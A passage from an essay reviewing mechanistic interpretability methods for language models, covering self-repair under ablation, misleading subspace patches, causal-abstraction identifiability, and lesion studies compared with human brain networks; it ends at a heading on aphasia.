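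McGrath and colleagues found a partial version of this pattern in a model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading candidate, lowered it less. Together these two changes account for the 70% recovery in the middle layers mentioned earlier.

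B follows the rule "2 minus A" even when A is intact, so it isn't a backup that switches on when A fails. Such a backup might contribute 0 while A is intact and 2 as soon as A changes at all. Both rules produce the table above, so removing components can't distinguish them, but weakening A from 2 to 1 can. Under the first rule, B then contributes 1 and the output stays at 2, while under the second, B contributes 2 and the output rises to 3.

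Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on their true and false statements. In each of the four models, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer, and they weakened or reversed these neurons' signal in steps. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those responded in the direction that counteracted the change. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). Many of these components already reduced the preference for the right answer in the unmodified model. When the signal weakened, they reduced it less, which looks like repair if the researcher compares only the model's behavior before and after the change.

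Ahmad and colleagues think that this explains self-repair in general, but their evidence comes mainly from one task. Two other studies from the same year suggest that the evidence is more mixed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that known backup heads show up after the removal of the three particular heads they back up, but not after the removal of other sets of three, which were chosen from 5,000 random sets for doing the most similar damage. This fits a fixed connection between particular components and counts against the idea that backups respond to damage in general.

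*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment that removed ten heads from a small Pythia model one by one. As the heads were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the answer almost stopped doing so. Blocking only the direct route from the removed heads to the backups did not produce the backup response. The backups must therefore react at least partly to changes elsewhere in the network, which makes their behaviour harder to predict from a simple rule about two components.

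Researchers can deal with compensation by removing suspected backups together with the main component, or by holding later components at their normal values. Joint removal works only if they know which components to suspect, because there are too many combinations to test them all. Holding components fixed creates another unnatural mixture of activations, and it hides components that act mainly by providing input to later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect on the output, so a researcher who relied only on direct effects would dismiss them as unimportant.

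### A pathway the model doesn't normally use

A patch can also produce the expected answer by a route that carries nothing in ordinary use. This can happen when researchers replace only part of an activation, such as its value along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network of three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

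$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\times h_1 + 2\times h_2 + 1\times h_3$$

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always 0.

Now run the network on an input of 1 and patch in activations from an input of 5. Patching the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two units also gives 5. The two inputs differ by 4 on the first unit, and the patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each:

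$$(1, 0, 1) \rightarrow (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2\times 2 + 1\times 1 = 5$$

The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second turns it into a change in the output. Anyone who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores its input along this direction. In ordinary use, however, the direction has no influence on the output, because only the first unit varies and it has no connection to the output.

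In GPT-2 Small, each feed-forward layer turns the activations of 3,072 neurons into a vector of 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions in which the activations can vary therefore have no effect on that vector.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small as it completed sentences about Mary and John. They trained one direction in the feed-forward part of layer 8, and another in the residual stream after that layer, so that patching along either one would make the model choose the wrong name. Earlier work had found that this feed-forward part contributes very little to the task.

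| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward part | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

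Patching the whole feed-forward part slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues took out the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, as we would expect if the patch worked like the one in the three-unit network. The direction in the residual stream easily passed the same test.

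Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, so a rank-one edit like the Space Needle one can also work by activating a dormant pathway. That would explain why researchers can edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think the effects it describes simply reflect how networks spread information over many units. They also point out that the test would reject the right answer in the three-unit network, where everyone agrees that the third unit is the real pathway. Changes to the second and third units can cancel each other out, so part of the third unit's direction also counts as disconnected. If we remove that part, the patch moves the output only from 1 to 1.8,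 instead of to 5.

This is a good objection to relying on that test alone, but it doesn't explain how one direction could have a much larger effect than the whole layer that contains it. Comparing the direction with the layer doesn't require dividing the direction into parts.

*Whose Effect Is It?* proposes routinely comparing the effect of patching part of an activation with the effect of patching all of it. If we divide an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part separately add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. The usual training method favours such parts because it keeps rewarding larger effects. In six small models that judged film reviews, patching directions trained this way in the last activation before the output moved the answer 2.0 to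 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire activation. In the paper's wider tests, most of the excess disappeared when the training aimed to match the effect of patching the whole activation instead.

The check catches exaggerated effects, but a direction can pass it and still be misleading. In the three-unit network, replacing all three units raises the output by 4, and so does patching along the misleading direction. The third unit contributes another 4 and the remaining direction contributes −4, so the three effects still sum to 4.

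### Measures and prompts that miss the function

Makelov and Wu disagree partly about how to measure a patch's success. Wu and colleagues count how often the patch flips the model's answer. It did so in 4.2% of cases, while their own studies routinely reach much higher rates, such as 85%, so they conclude that the direction in the feed-forward part is a null result. Makelov and colleagues instead measure how much the patch reduces the model's preference, which was 46.7%. They argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter a great deal without changing the answer by itself. They estimate that three components of this strength would reliably flip it.

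The prompts matter at least as much when the supposed function is psychological. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) studied the jealousy people feel when someone outperforms them, using eight open models. Psychologists have proposed that this jealousy is stronger when the activity matters to the person's self-image. Shou and Guan had another language model write 200 pairs of short scenes for each of three concepts: the other person's better performance, the activity's importance to self-image, and jealousy itself. For each concept, they averaged the difference in activations within pairs to get a direction. They then removed the overlap between directions and used steering to test how the first two factors affected the models' judgements of jealousy. They conclude that the models represent jealousy as a combination of these two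 factors, broadly as the psychological theory describes.

The jealousy study also included a control factor that should be unrelated to jealousy, whether the scene took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Few studies of this kind have such a control, and it helps rule out the possibility that any direction extracted this way would appear to matter. But it can't rule out factors closely related to jealousy. In the scenes with a superior rival, the main character does badly while someone else excels. Unless the comparison scenes contain the same failure, the direction may partly represent disappointment or bad news. Steering along it would still raise the judgements of jealousy, and the day of the week would still have no effect. A control in which the character fails and nobody else succeeds would be more informative than the day of the week.

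Jonas and Kording suggest that they could have learned much more by removing transistors if the processor had only repeated one mathematical operation. They consider isolating a single function in this way extremely difficult or impossible in neuroscience, because even simple behaviour involves many processes. It is easier with a language model, since researchers can write thousands of prompts that differ in grammatical number and almost nothing else. The researchers then have to find out whether the component does the same job in ordinary text, where number, topic and meaning all vary together.

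### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't by itself justify a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to research on language models, with refusals of harmful requests as their main example. For subject-verb agreement, the rungs look like this:

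| Rung | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Association** | Can we predict a plural verb from the activation at "keys"? | A classifier that reads number from activations |
| **Intervention** | Does replacing the activation change the verb, on average over a set of prompts? | Activation patching |
| **Counterfactual** | In this run, which produced "are", would the model have produced "is" if it had represented the subject as singular? | Patching, plus knowledge of how the activation represents number |

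Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims remain "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision, meaning some independent information about the concepts involved. In Pearl's account, answering a counterfactual question takes three steps. We infer the background conditions behind what actually happened, change the variable of interest, and calculate what would have followed under the same conditions. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching carries out the change but lacks the causal model required for the other two steps.

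This seems to contradict the great advantage of experiments on models, that researchers can run the same input twice and see both outcomes. I think the requirement is too strict for a claim about the activation itself. McGrath and colleagues treat the prompt as the only outside variable in a language model, so running the same prompt again restores the background conditions exactly. If the model picks its words at random, the random numbers are outside variables too, but researchers can save and reuse them. If the model produces "is" after the replacement, we have observed what that run would have produced with the replacement activation.

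We have not observed what would have happened if the model had represented the subject as singular. Suppose the activation depends on number and on other things:

$$a = g(\text{number},\ \text{everything else})$$

To change only the grammatical number, a researcher would have to insert $g(\text{singular}, \text{everything else})$, with the second part unchanged. The value copied from "The key to the cabinet" may also differ in other ways, such as in what it encodes about the word "key" or how often that word follows "the". We can't tell whether only the number has changed unless we already know $g$, which the experiment was meant to investigate. More varied swaps would rule out some possibilities, but several complete explanations could still fit the results equally well.

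Researchers observe the effect of replacing an activation and infer from it the effect of changing the concept. Published papers often don't distinguish the two. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might report a patching result and say that a component "encodes" a concept. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

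### Should researchers have to state their assumptions?

Zezheng Lin (not the Lin who wrote the guide for psychologists) and Fengming Liu argue that researchers should say explicitly what has to be true for an experiment to support its conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call these conditions identification assumptions. For activation patching they list three:

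- The components under study account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch doesn't activate dormant pathways.
- The measure reflects the property of interest.

Compensation, Makelov's dormant direction and the dispute over flipped answers show how each of these can fail.

In May 2026, Lin and Liu published an audit of how often papers disclose such assumptions. None of the ten papers in their main sample devoted a section to the assumptions. Six discussed some of them elsewhere, and four stated none. Lin and Liu chose the ten to cover different methods, and only one person coded the papers, so they don't offer the result as an estimate for the whole field.

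Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no section on assumptions in any of them. This adds little evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the main text has such a section. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all for just 57% of the papers, with a kappa of only 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. That may be true, but the disagreement also means that the finer counts are unreliable.

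The audit is modest evidence that researchers rarely set out their assumptions in one place, but not that they ignore them. Makelov's paper also has no section listing its assumptions, even though it is almost entirely about them.

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, number the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They acknowledge the worry that this could become a box-ticking exercise. A more basic objection is that researchers don't need a list of assumptions if they test their findings thoroughly enough with new prompts, new models and different methods. Joshi and colleagues discuss a related position from Neel Nanda and colleagues, that researchers should judge an interpretation by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive testing goes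 some way towards showing that a method is reliable, but they object that success on one task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task and fail on others.

Testing can uncover a false assumption that nobody wrote down. In GPT-2 Small, comparing one direction with the whole layer exposes the problem even if nobody listed "no dormant pathways" as a condition. But agreement between methods is little evidence if they share the same weakness. In the example where B contributes 2 minus A, the output is 2 whatever value A takes. Zero, mean and resample ablation would therefore all suggest that A does nothing, as would tests on any number of new prompts where B follows the same rule. A researcher who had written down "no other component compensates" would have had a reason to hold B fixed, and would have found that A was producing the whole output.

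## Do the interventions single out one mechanism?

Even if every intervention works as intended, with realistic activations, no compensation by other components and no dormant pathways switching on, the results might still fit several explanations of how the model produces its behaviour. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Similarly, an explanation of a model is identifiable if the evidence rules out every other explanation. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish. In that case, the evidence supports the set as a whole without favouring any one explanation in it.

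### A case with two inputs

Consider a system that answers 1 when exactly one of two statements, $a$ and $b$, is true, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function XOR. Here are two algorithms for it:

- **Either but not both:** ($a$ or $b$) and not ($a$ and $b$)
- **One without the other:** ($a$ and not $b$) or ($b$ and not $a$)

| $a$ | $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and not $b$ | $b$ and not $a$ | Answer |
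|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Both algorithms give the same answer for all four possible inputs, so testing the outputs can't distinguish them. An intervention might, because their intermediate values differ. Suppose one neuron holds an intermediate value. We run the system on $a=0, b=1$, which gives 1, but replace the neuron's value with the one it has when $a=0, b=0$. If the neuron holds "$a$ or $b$", its value drops from 1 to 0 and the answer changes to 0. If it holds "$a$ and not $b$", its value is 0 for both inputs, so the answer stays at 1.

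This works only if those are the only two possibilities. The answer would also change to 0 if the neuron held "$b$ and not $a$", and would also stay at 1 if it held "$a$ and $b$". So each result fits both algorithms until we know which intermediate value the neuron is supposed to hold.

If we know that a neuron holds exactly one of the four values, we can find out which one by trying all 16 combinations of a starting input and a replacement input, because each value gives a different pattern of answers. In a trained network, a value may be spread over many neurons and mixed with others, so researchers have to search for its location. They usually count it as found when swaps there give the results the algorithm predicts, which means they use the same results to find the location and to test the algorithm.

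A network can even pass the full test for both algorithms. For example, its first layer could compute "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$", and also copy $a$. The second layer would use these to work out whether exactly one statement is true and, if so, which one, giving it the values "$a$ and not $b$" and "$b$ and not $a$". The output would be 1 if either value is 1. Swaps in the first layer would then have exactly the effects that *either but not both* predicts, and swaps in the second would have exactly those that *one without the other* predicts.

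### Counting the explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on logic functions like this one. The networks were small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons.

They searched in two ways, which correspond to two common strategies in research on large models. The first search looked for circuits that compute the function on their own, then assigned each neuron in a circuit a logical operation consistent with its activations. The second started from an algorithm and looked for neurons where every swap gave the predicted answer. Neither search produced a unique explanation:

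| What they asked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Which circuit computes the function? | 85 circuits, all with perfect accuracy |
| What do the neurons in a circuit compute? | 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm matches the network under swaps? | Both of the two they tried |
| Where in the network is the algorithm? | 159 perfect placements across the two algorithms |

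They tested another network trained on XOR against all 56 formulas for XOR that a network of its depth could contain. Four of the formulas matched perfectly, in 12 placements altogether.

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from this second network. In 12 of them, one first-layer neuron computes "not both" and its neighbour computes "neither". In the other 12, the two neurons swap roles. Both neurons can be interpreted either way because their activations fall as more of the statements become true. A neuron computes "neither" if we count its activation as high only when no statement is true, and "not both" if we also count it as high when one statement is true.

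Both neurons might instead carry a rough count of the true statements, but the search allowed only two-valued interpretations. The enormous number of interpretations is therefore at least partly a result of forcing graded activations into logical operations.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

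Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn many more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these experiments how many explanations would fit a language model. Méloux and colleagues also tested a somewhat larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each did those layers' work perfectly.

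### When the map does the computing

The intermediate values of an algorithm don't have to be stored in separate neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that detects when the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find groups of neurons that held these results, but after rotating the activations they found directions that did.

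A researcher can use a map, such as a rotation, to convert a layer's activations into new numbers, swap one of those numbers, and then convert everything back. In work on causal abstraction, researchers usually train the map so that the swaps succeed as often as possible.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, which makes this test uninformative. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

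The XOR case shows how this can happen. Each of the four inputs produces a different activation in a layer. Suppose we want to show that the layer holds "$a$ or $b$". Our map turns each activation into two numbers, the correct value of "$a$ or $b$" and a code for the input it came from. If we replace the first number with its value from an input where it is different, we get a pair that no real input produces. The map still has to turn that pair into an activation, and we can design it to return one that leads to the answer we need. Another map could do the same for "$a$ and not $b$", so both algorithms would pass however the network computes XOR.

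Geiger and colleagues compare the result to an old problem in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object can be said to run a computer program. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the object to have the same causal structure as the program. The new proof suggests that this requirement isn't enough unless the mapping is also restricted.

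Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such maps in practice. They began with small networks that performed the task with two pairs of objects. Linear maps did substantially worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally be evidence about where the network holds its intermediate results. With non-linear maps the difference disappeared, and the swaps succeeded almost every time in every layer, and more than 80% of the time even in networks with random weights. But training does not always find a map that exists. For an algorithm that begins by copying the first object, success stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small.

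They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on completing sentences like the earlier one in which John gives Mary a drink. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With non-linear maps, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, they succeeded nearly every time only in the fully trained model.

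According to Lin and Liu, causal abstraction assumes, among other things, that the search finds genuine alignments rather than statistical artefacts. This assumption clearly failed for the untrained model with the perfect score, because that model had no algorithm to find.

### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, or only rotations. This makes sense if models store the relevant variables along directions in their activations, as they do for many features but perhaps not all. If a linear map fails, the algorithm may be absent, or the model may store its variables in a more complicated way.

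Linear maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked in Pythia-1b for an algorithm they were sure the model doesn't use: choose a singular verb if the subject is a man and a plural verb if the subject is a woman. They trained a map that rotated the model's activations and then applied a linear transformation to two of the resulting numbers. Swapping one of those numbers between prompts such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" strongly shifted the model's choice of verb in the way the algorithm predicts.

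In a simplified version with invented numbers, an activation has one value for gender (−1 for a man, +1 for a woman) and one for the verb (negative for singular, positive for plural). Both subjects are singular, so "the man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (1, −1). Swapping in the woman's value along the direction halfway between the gender and verb axes moves the man's activation to (0, 0), on the border between singular and plural. A map that can also stretch the difference between the two activations can move it to (1, 2), which is clearly plural. The gender value differs between the two prompts, and the map transfers that difference to the verb value, although the model itself does not connect the two.

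This resembles the misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues found, but here both numbers can be active and connected in ordinary use, so a check for unused pathways could miss this case.

Sutter and colleagues found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, because the algorithm was plausible. People adding 27 and 64 often carry a 1 from the units to the tens. Researchers using only a rotation had failed to find a variable for the carried 1 in this model. With the more flexible map, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 could change the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two directions involved reduced accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model can evidently add well without them, although other components may have compensated.

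A second check compared the direction that separated the prompts with the direction that changed the output. The two were perpendicular in both suspicious cases, but could line up in real subject-verb agreement. Neither check proves that a variable is genuine, but both take little effort and would have caught the false carry.

Other papers restrict the map in different ways. Agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables, so *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which gives each one a separate block of the network's variables. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations with linear maps that can't lengthen a vector. This limit should make it harder to stretch small differences the way the false agreement map did. It may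 not be enough, because Sutter and colleagues also prove that rotations, which stretch nothing, can produce the same kind of false variable under stricter conditions.

### Do we need a single explanation?

One reply is that an explanation only has to let us predict and control the model. If several do so equally well, we can use whichever is most convenient. Geiger and colleagues accept a version of this view when they define "implement". They say a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if a map gives complete control over the network in terms of that algorithm, but they don't think every such claim explains much.

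The two algorithms for XOR predict answers equally well, but they offer different ways to control the system. Suppose we want it to answer 1 whenever at least one statement is true. If the network uses *either but not both*, we can hold "$a$ and $b$" at 0, but if it uses *one without the other*, no fixed setting of either intermediate value would work. So it matters which algorithm we believe, unless the network is like the imaginary one that passes both tests, where both sets of controls work.

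The pragmatic reply keeps the explanations useful but gives up the claim about mechanism. That could be enough for an engineer, but Lin's guide offers interventions to psychologists as evidence about how a model represents and processes information. Being able to control the model doesn't settle that question if rival accounts give the same control.

Simplicity is a more promising way to choose, but it depends on what we count as one step. If "and", "or" and "not" each count as a step, *either but not both* takes four steps and *one without the other* takes five. If "and not" counts as a single step, both take three. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments either, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Simplicity does help to rule out formulas with unnecessary steps, such as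 two of the four that matched their second XOR network, which check "$a$ or $b$" twice.

Testing on new inputs is stronger evidence. XOR has no new inputs as long as $a$ and $b$ must be 0 or 1, but a neural network also accepts 0.5 for both. If the network computes "$a$ or $b$" and "$a$ and $b$" from the *sum* of the inputs, it will answer 1, because the sum is 1, as it is when exactly one input is true. If it computes "$a$ and not $b$" and "$b$ and not $a$" from the *difference*, it will answer 0, because the difference is 0, as it is when both inputs are true or both are false. This test doesn't require us to know where the network stores anything, but it assumes that the network computes the intermediate values in one of these two ways.

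Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation is the best reason to restrict the map. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and decides whether the two pairs match in the same way. If the child uses a general algorithm, they should still answer correctly when we replace the faces with arrows. We have little reason to expect this if we describe the algorithm in terms foreign to how the system works.

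When Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the non-linear maps, using sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, the swaps mostly stopped working. But the map that connected gender to verb number passed on prompts held back from training. New examples of the same kind can expose a map that has memorised its training data, but not a false connection that holds for all such examples.

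The last reply is that the surviving explanations may describe the same cognitive mechanism. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. Location makes no difference to a claim about a cognitive mechanism, so many of their thousands of explanations would count as one.

Even the different algorithms may have a lot in common. All four formulas that matched the second XOR network compute whether at least one statement is true and whether both are, or the negations of these, and then combine the results. None has "$a$ and not $b$" as an intermediate value. We don't need to choose among the four to decide which of our two algorithms the network uses, because they all support *either but not both*.

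The same reasoning can preserve part of the claim about subject-verb agreement. A model carries information about number from the noun to the verb whether it has a two-valued number variable or marks only plurals, so the evidence can support this weaker claim. Méloux and colleagues could see what the surviving formulas shared because they had tested all 56. But nobody can list every algorithm a language model might use for agreement, so researchers can only check what the explanations they have thought of have in common.

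## Do lesioned language models break down as people do?

Neuropsychologists study which abilities fail together after brain damage, which they can do without knowing the brain's algorithms. Several research groups now study language models in the same way. If the same abilities failed together in damaged models as in people with brain damage, that would suggest that the two are organised alike, even if we didn't know what algorithms either one uses.

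Some of these groups test whether language, arithmetic and social reasoning depend on different parts of a model, as they seem to in the brain. Others damage a model and compare the text it produces with the speech of people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Work on separate abilities has found a fairly good match with people, but the most detailed comparison with aphasia found a poor one.

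### Separate parts for separate abilities

The language network is a set of brain areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond strongly to language in brain scans and much less to arithmetic or music. People with damage confined to these areas can lose much of their language and still calculate, reason and work out what others are thinking. Other areas respond to demanding problems of many kinds (the multiple demand network) or to thinking about other people's beliefs (the theory of mind network).

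Neuroscientists find a person's language network by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues used the same comparison on 18 language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, each 12 words long, and recorded every number in the residual stream after each layer. An 8-billion-weight Llama model has 131,072 of these numbers, or units. They defined the model's language network as the 1% of units that most reliably responded more to sentences than to made-up words.

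They then ablated these units in ten of the models. Removing 0.125% of all units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. With 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfoolfool". With random units removed instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". The same approach worked much less well for other abilities, finding units that mattered for reasoning in only three models and for social inference in only four.

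Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that these units form a language network. Some units in a transformer have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a search for large differences in activation will tend to pick them. Models depend so heavily on these outliers that storing them less precisely can ruin performance, and AlKhamissi and colleagues go further by setting them to zero. Removing random units is a weak control for this, because a random 1% contains few outliers. Mistral's "foxfool" also looks more like a general breakdown than a selective loss of grammar.

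Hanna and colleagues took a different approach in a study that has since appeared in *Computational Linguistics*. They chose five formal tasks, which test the form of language (subject-verb agreement and the plurals of made-up words, for example), and five functional ones, which also require knowledge or reasoning (such as naming a country's capital). In five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on each task when every other connection carried values from an altered prompt. They measured how much two such circuits overlap by dividing the connections they share by the connections in either:

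$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}$$

If models had a single network for the form of language, circuits for formal tasks should overlap a lot with one another and very little with circuits for functional tasks. The median overlap was only slightly higher between two formal tasks (0.15) than between a formal and a functional task (0.11). But differences in circuit size limit how high this measure can go. The agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and the circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3.00%, so their overlap would be only about 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

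Hanna and colleagues did find a separation when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse was true of functional circuits. Both results could be correct if a few shared connections account for most of a circuit's performance and the many minor ones vary from task to task.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

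Han and colleagues went further and divided reasoning into three kinds. Of their 46 tasks, 8 test language, 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 test physical reasoning and 9 test social reasoning. Each item is a pair of prompts with different correct answers. In one pair, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the model has to complete a sentence about how Ali feels. In another, someone drops a hollow rubber duck or a heavy iron chain into water. The six models came from four families and had 24 to 123 billion weights each.

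For each task, Han and colleagues selected the 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons with the highest attribution scores. They measured overlap as Hanna and colleagues did, and found that it averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. When they ablated one task's neurons while the model did another task, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the tasks shared a domain and 2.5 points if they didn't.

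| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference in lost accuracy was statistically significant in every domain except social reasoning.

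The models agreed well on how to rank the pairs of tasks. Han and colleagues compared two models' rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. τ averaged 0.70 for overlap and 0.59 for the effects of ablation. At a τ of 0.70, if one pair of tasks overlaps more than another in one model, it also does in a second model about 85% of the time.

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain, with 1,000 important neurons each, would share about 230 of them. Tasks from different domains would share about 58. So even within a domain, most of a task's important neurons are not shared with any one other task. But two random sets of this size would share only one or two neurons, so even tasks from different domains overlap more than chance would predict. As with the damaged networks of the 1990s, this is not enough to show that each domain has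 its own module.

The size of the effects depends on which values replace the ablated neurons' activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating formal-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points when the replacement values came from the altered prompt, but by only 8.0 when they were averages. For physical reasoning, the loss shrank from 14.9 points to 1.8. Values from the altered prompt push the model towards the wrong answer, whereas an average only removes information.

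The cut-off matters too. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between them for the top 0.05% of neurons, 4.3 times for the top 0.1%, and only 1.4 times for the top 5%. This may help to explain why Hanna and colleagues found so little separation. Their circuits were larger, up to a few per cent of a model's connections, and 0.15 divided by 0.11 is also about 1.4. (Connections and neurons are different units, so the comparison is rough.)

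Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, and the overlap in their neurons might merely reflect that. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small to check this. The model got both versions right for 77% of the language pairs but only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.67 times as much as tasks in different domains, but most of this came from language. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57, and the difference was only borderline significant. So the prompts alone don't produce the three reasoning domains.

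This control is useful but not decisive. GPT-2 failed mostly because it preferred the same answer to both versions of a question. Attribution scores measure what makes the answer change, so they have little to measure in GPT-2. We therefore wouldn't expect clear groups there, regardless of what produces them in larger models.

Han and colleagues also adjusted for prompt similarity. Sharing a domain still predicted a larger overlap, but the effect was much smaller when they measured similarity by comparing whole sentences (0.14 standard deviations) than when they used three simpler word-based measures (0.38 to 0.47). Layout could also contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks present two solved examples followed by a new case.

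The comparison with the brain is the weakest part of the study. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested directly on brains. They assigned each task to a brain network according to what neuroscientists think that network does. The results therefore show that the models' neurons group the tasks much as a cognitive neuroscientist would. This is striking, but comparing models with brains would require scanning people doing the same tasks.

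Some neuroscientists also question the human side of the comparison. Hanna and colleagues note objections to how heavily research on the language network relies on brain scans, and to separating formal from functional language at all.

### Lesions and aphasia

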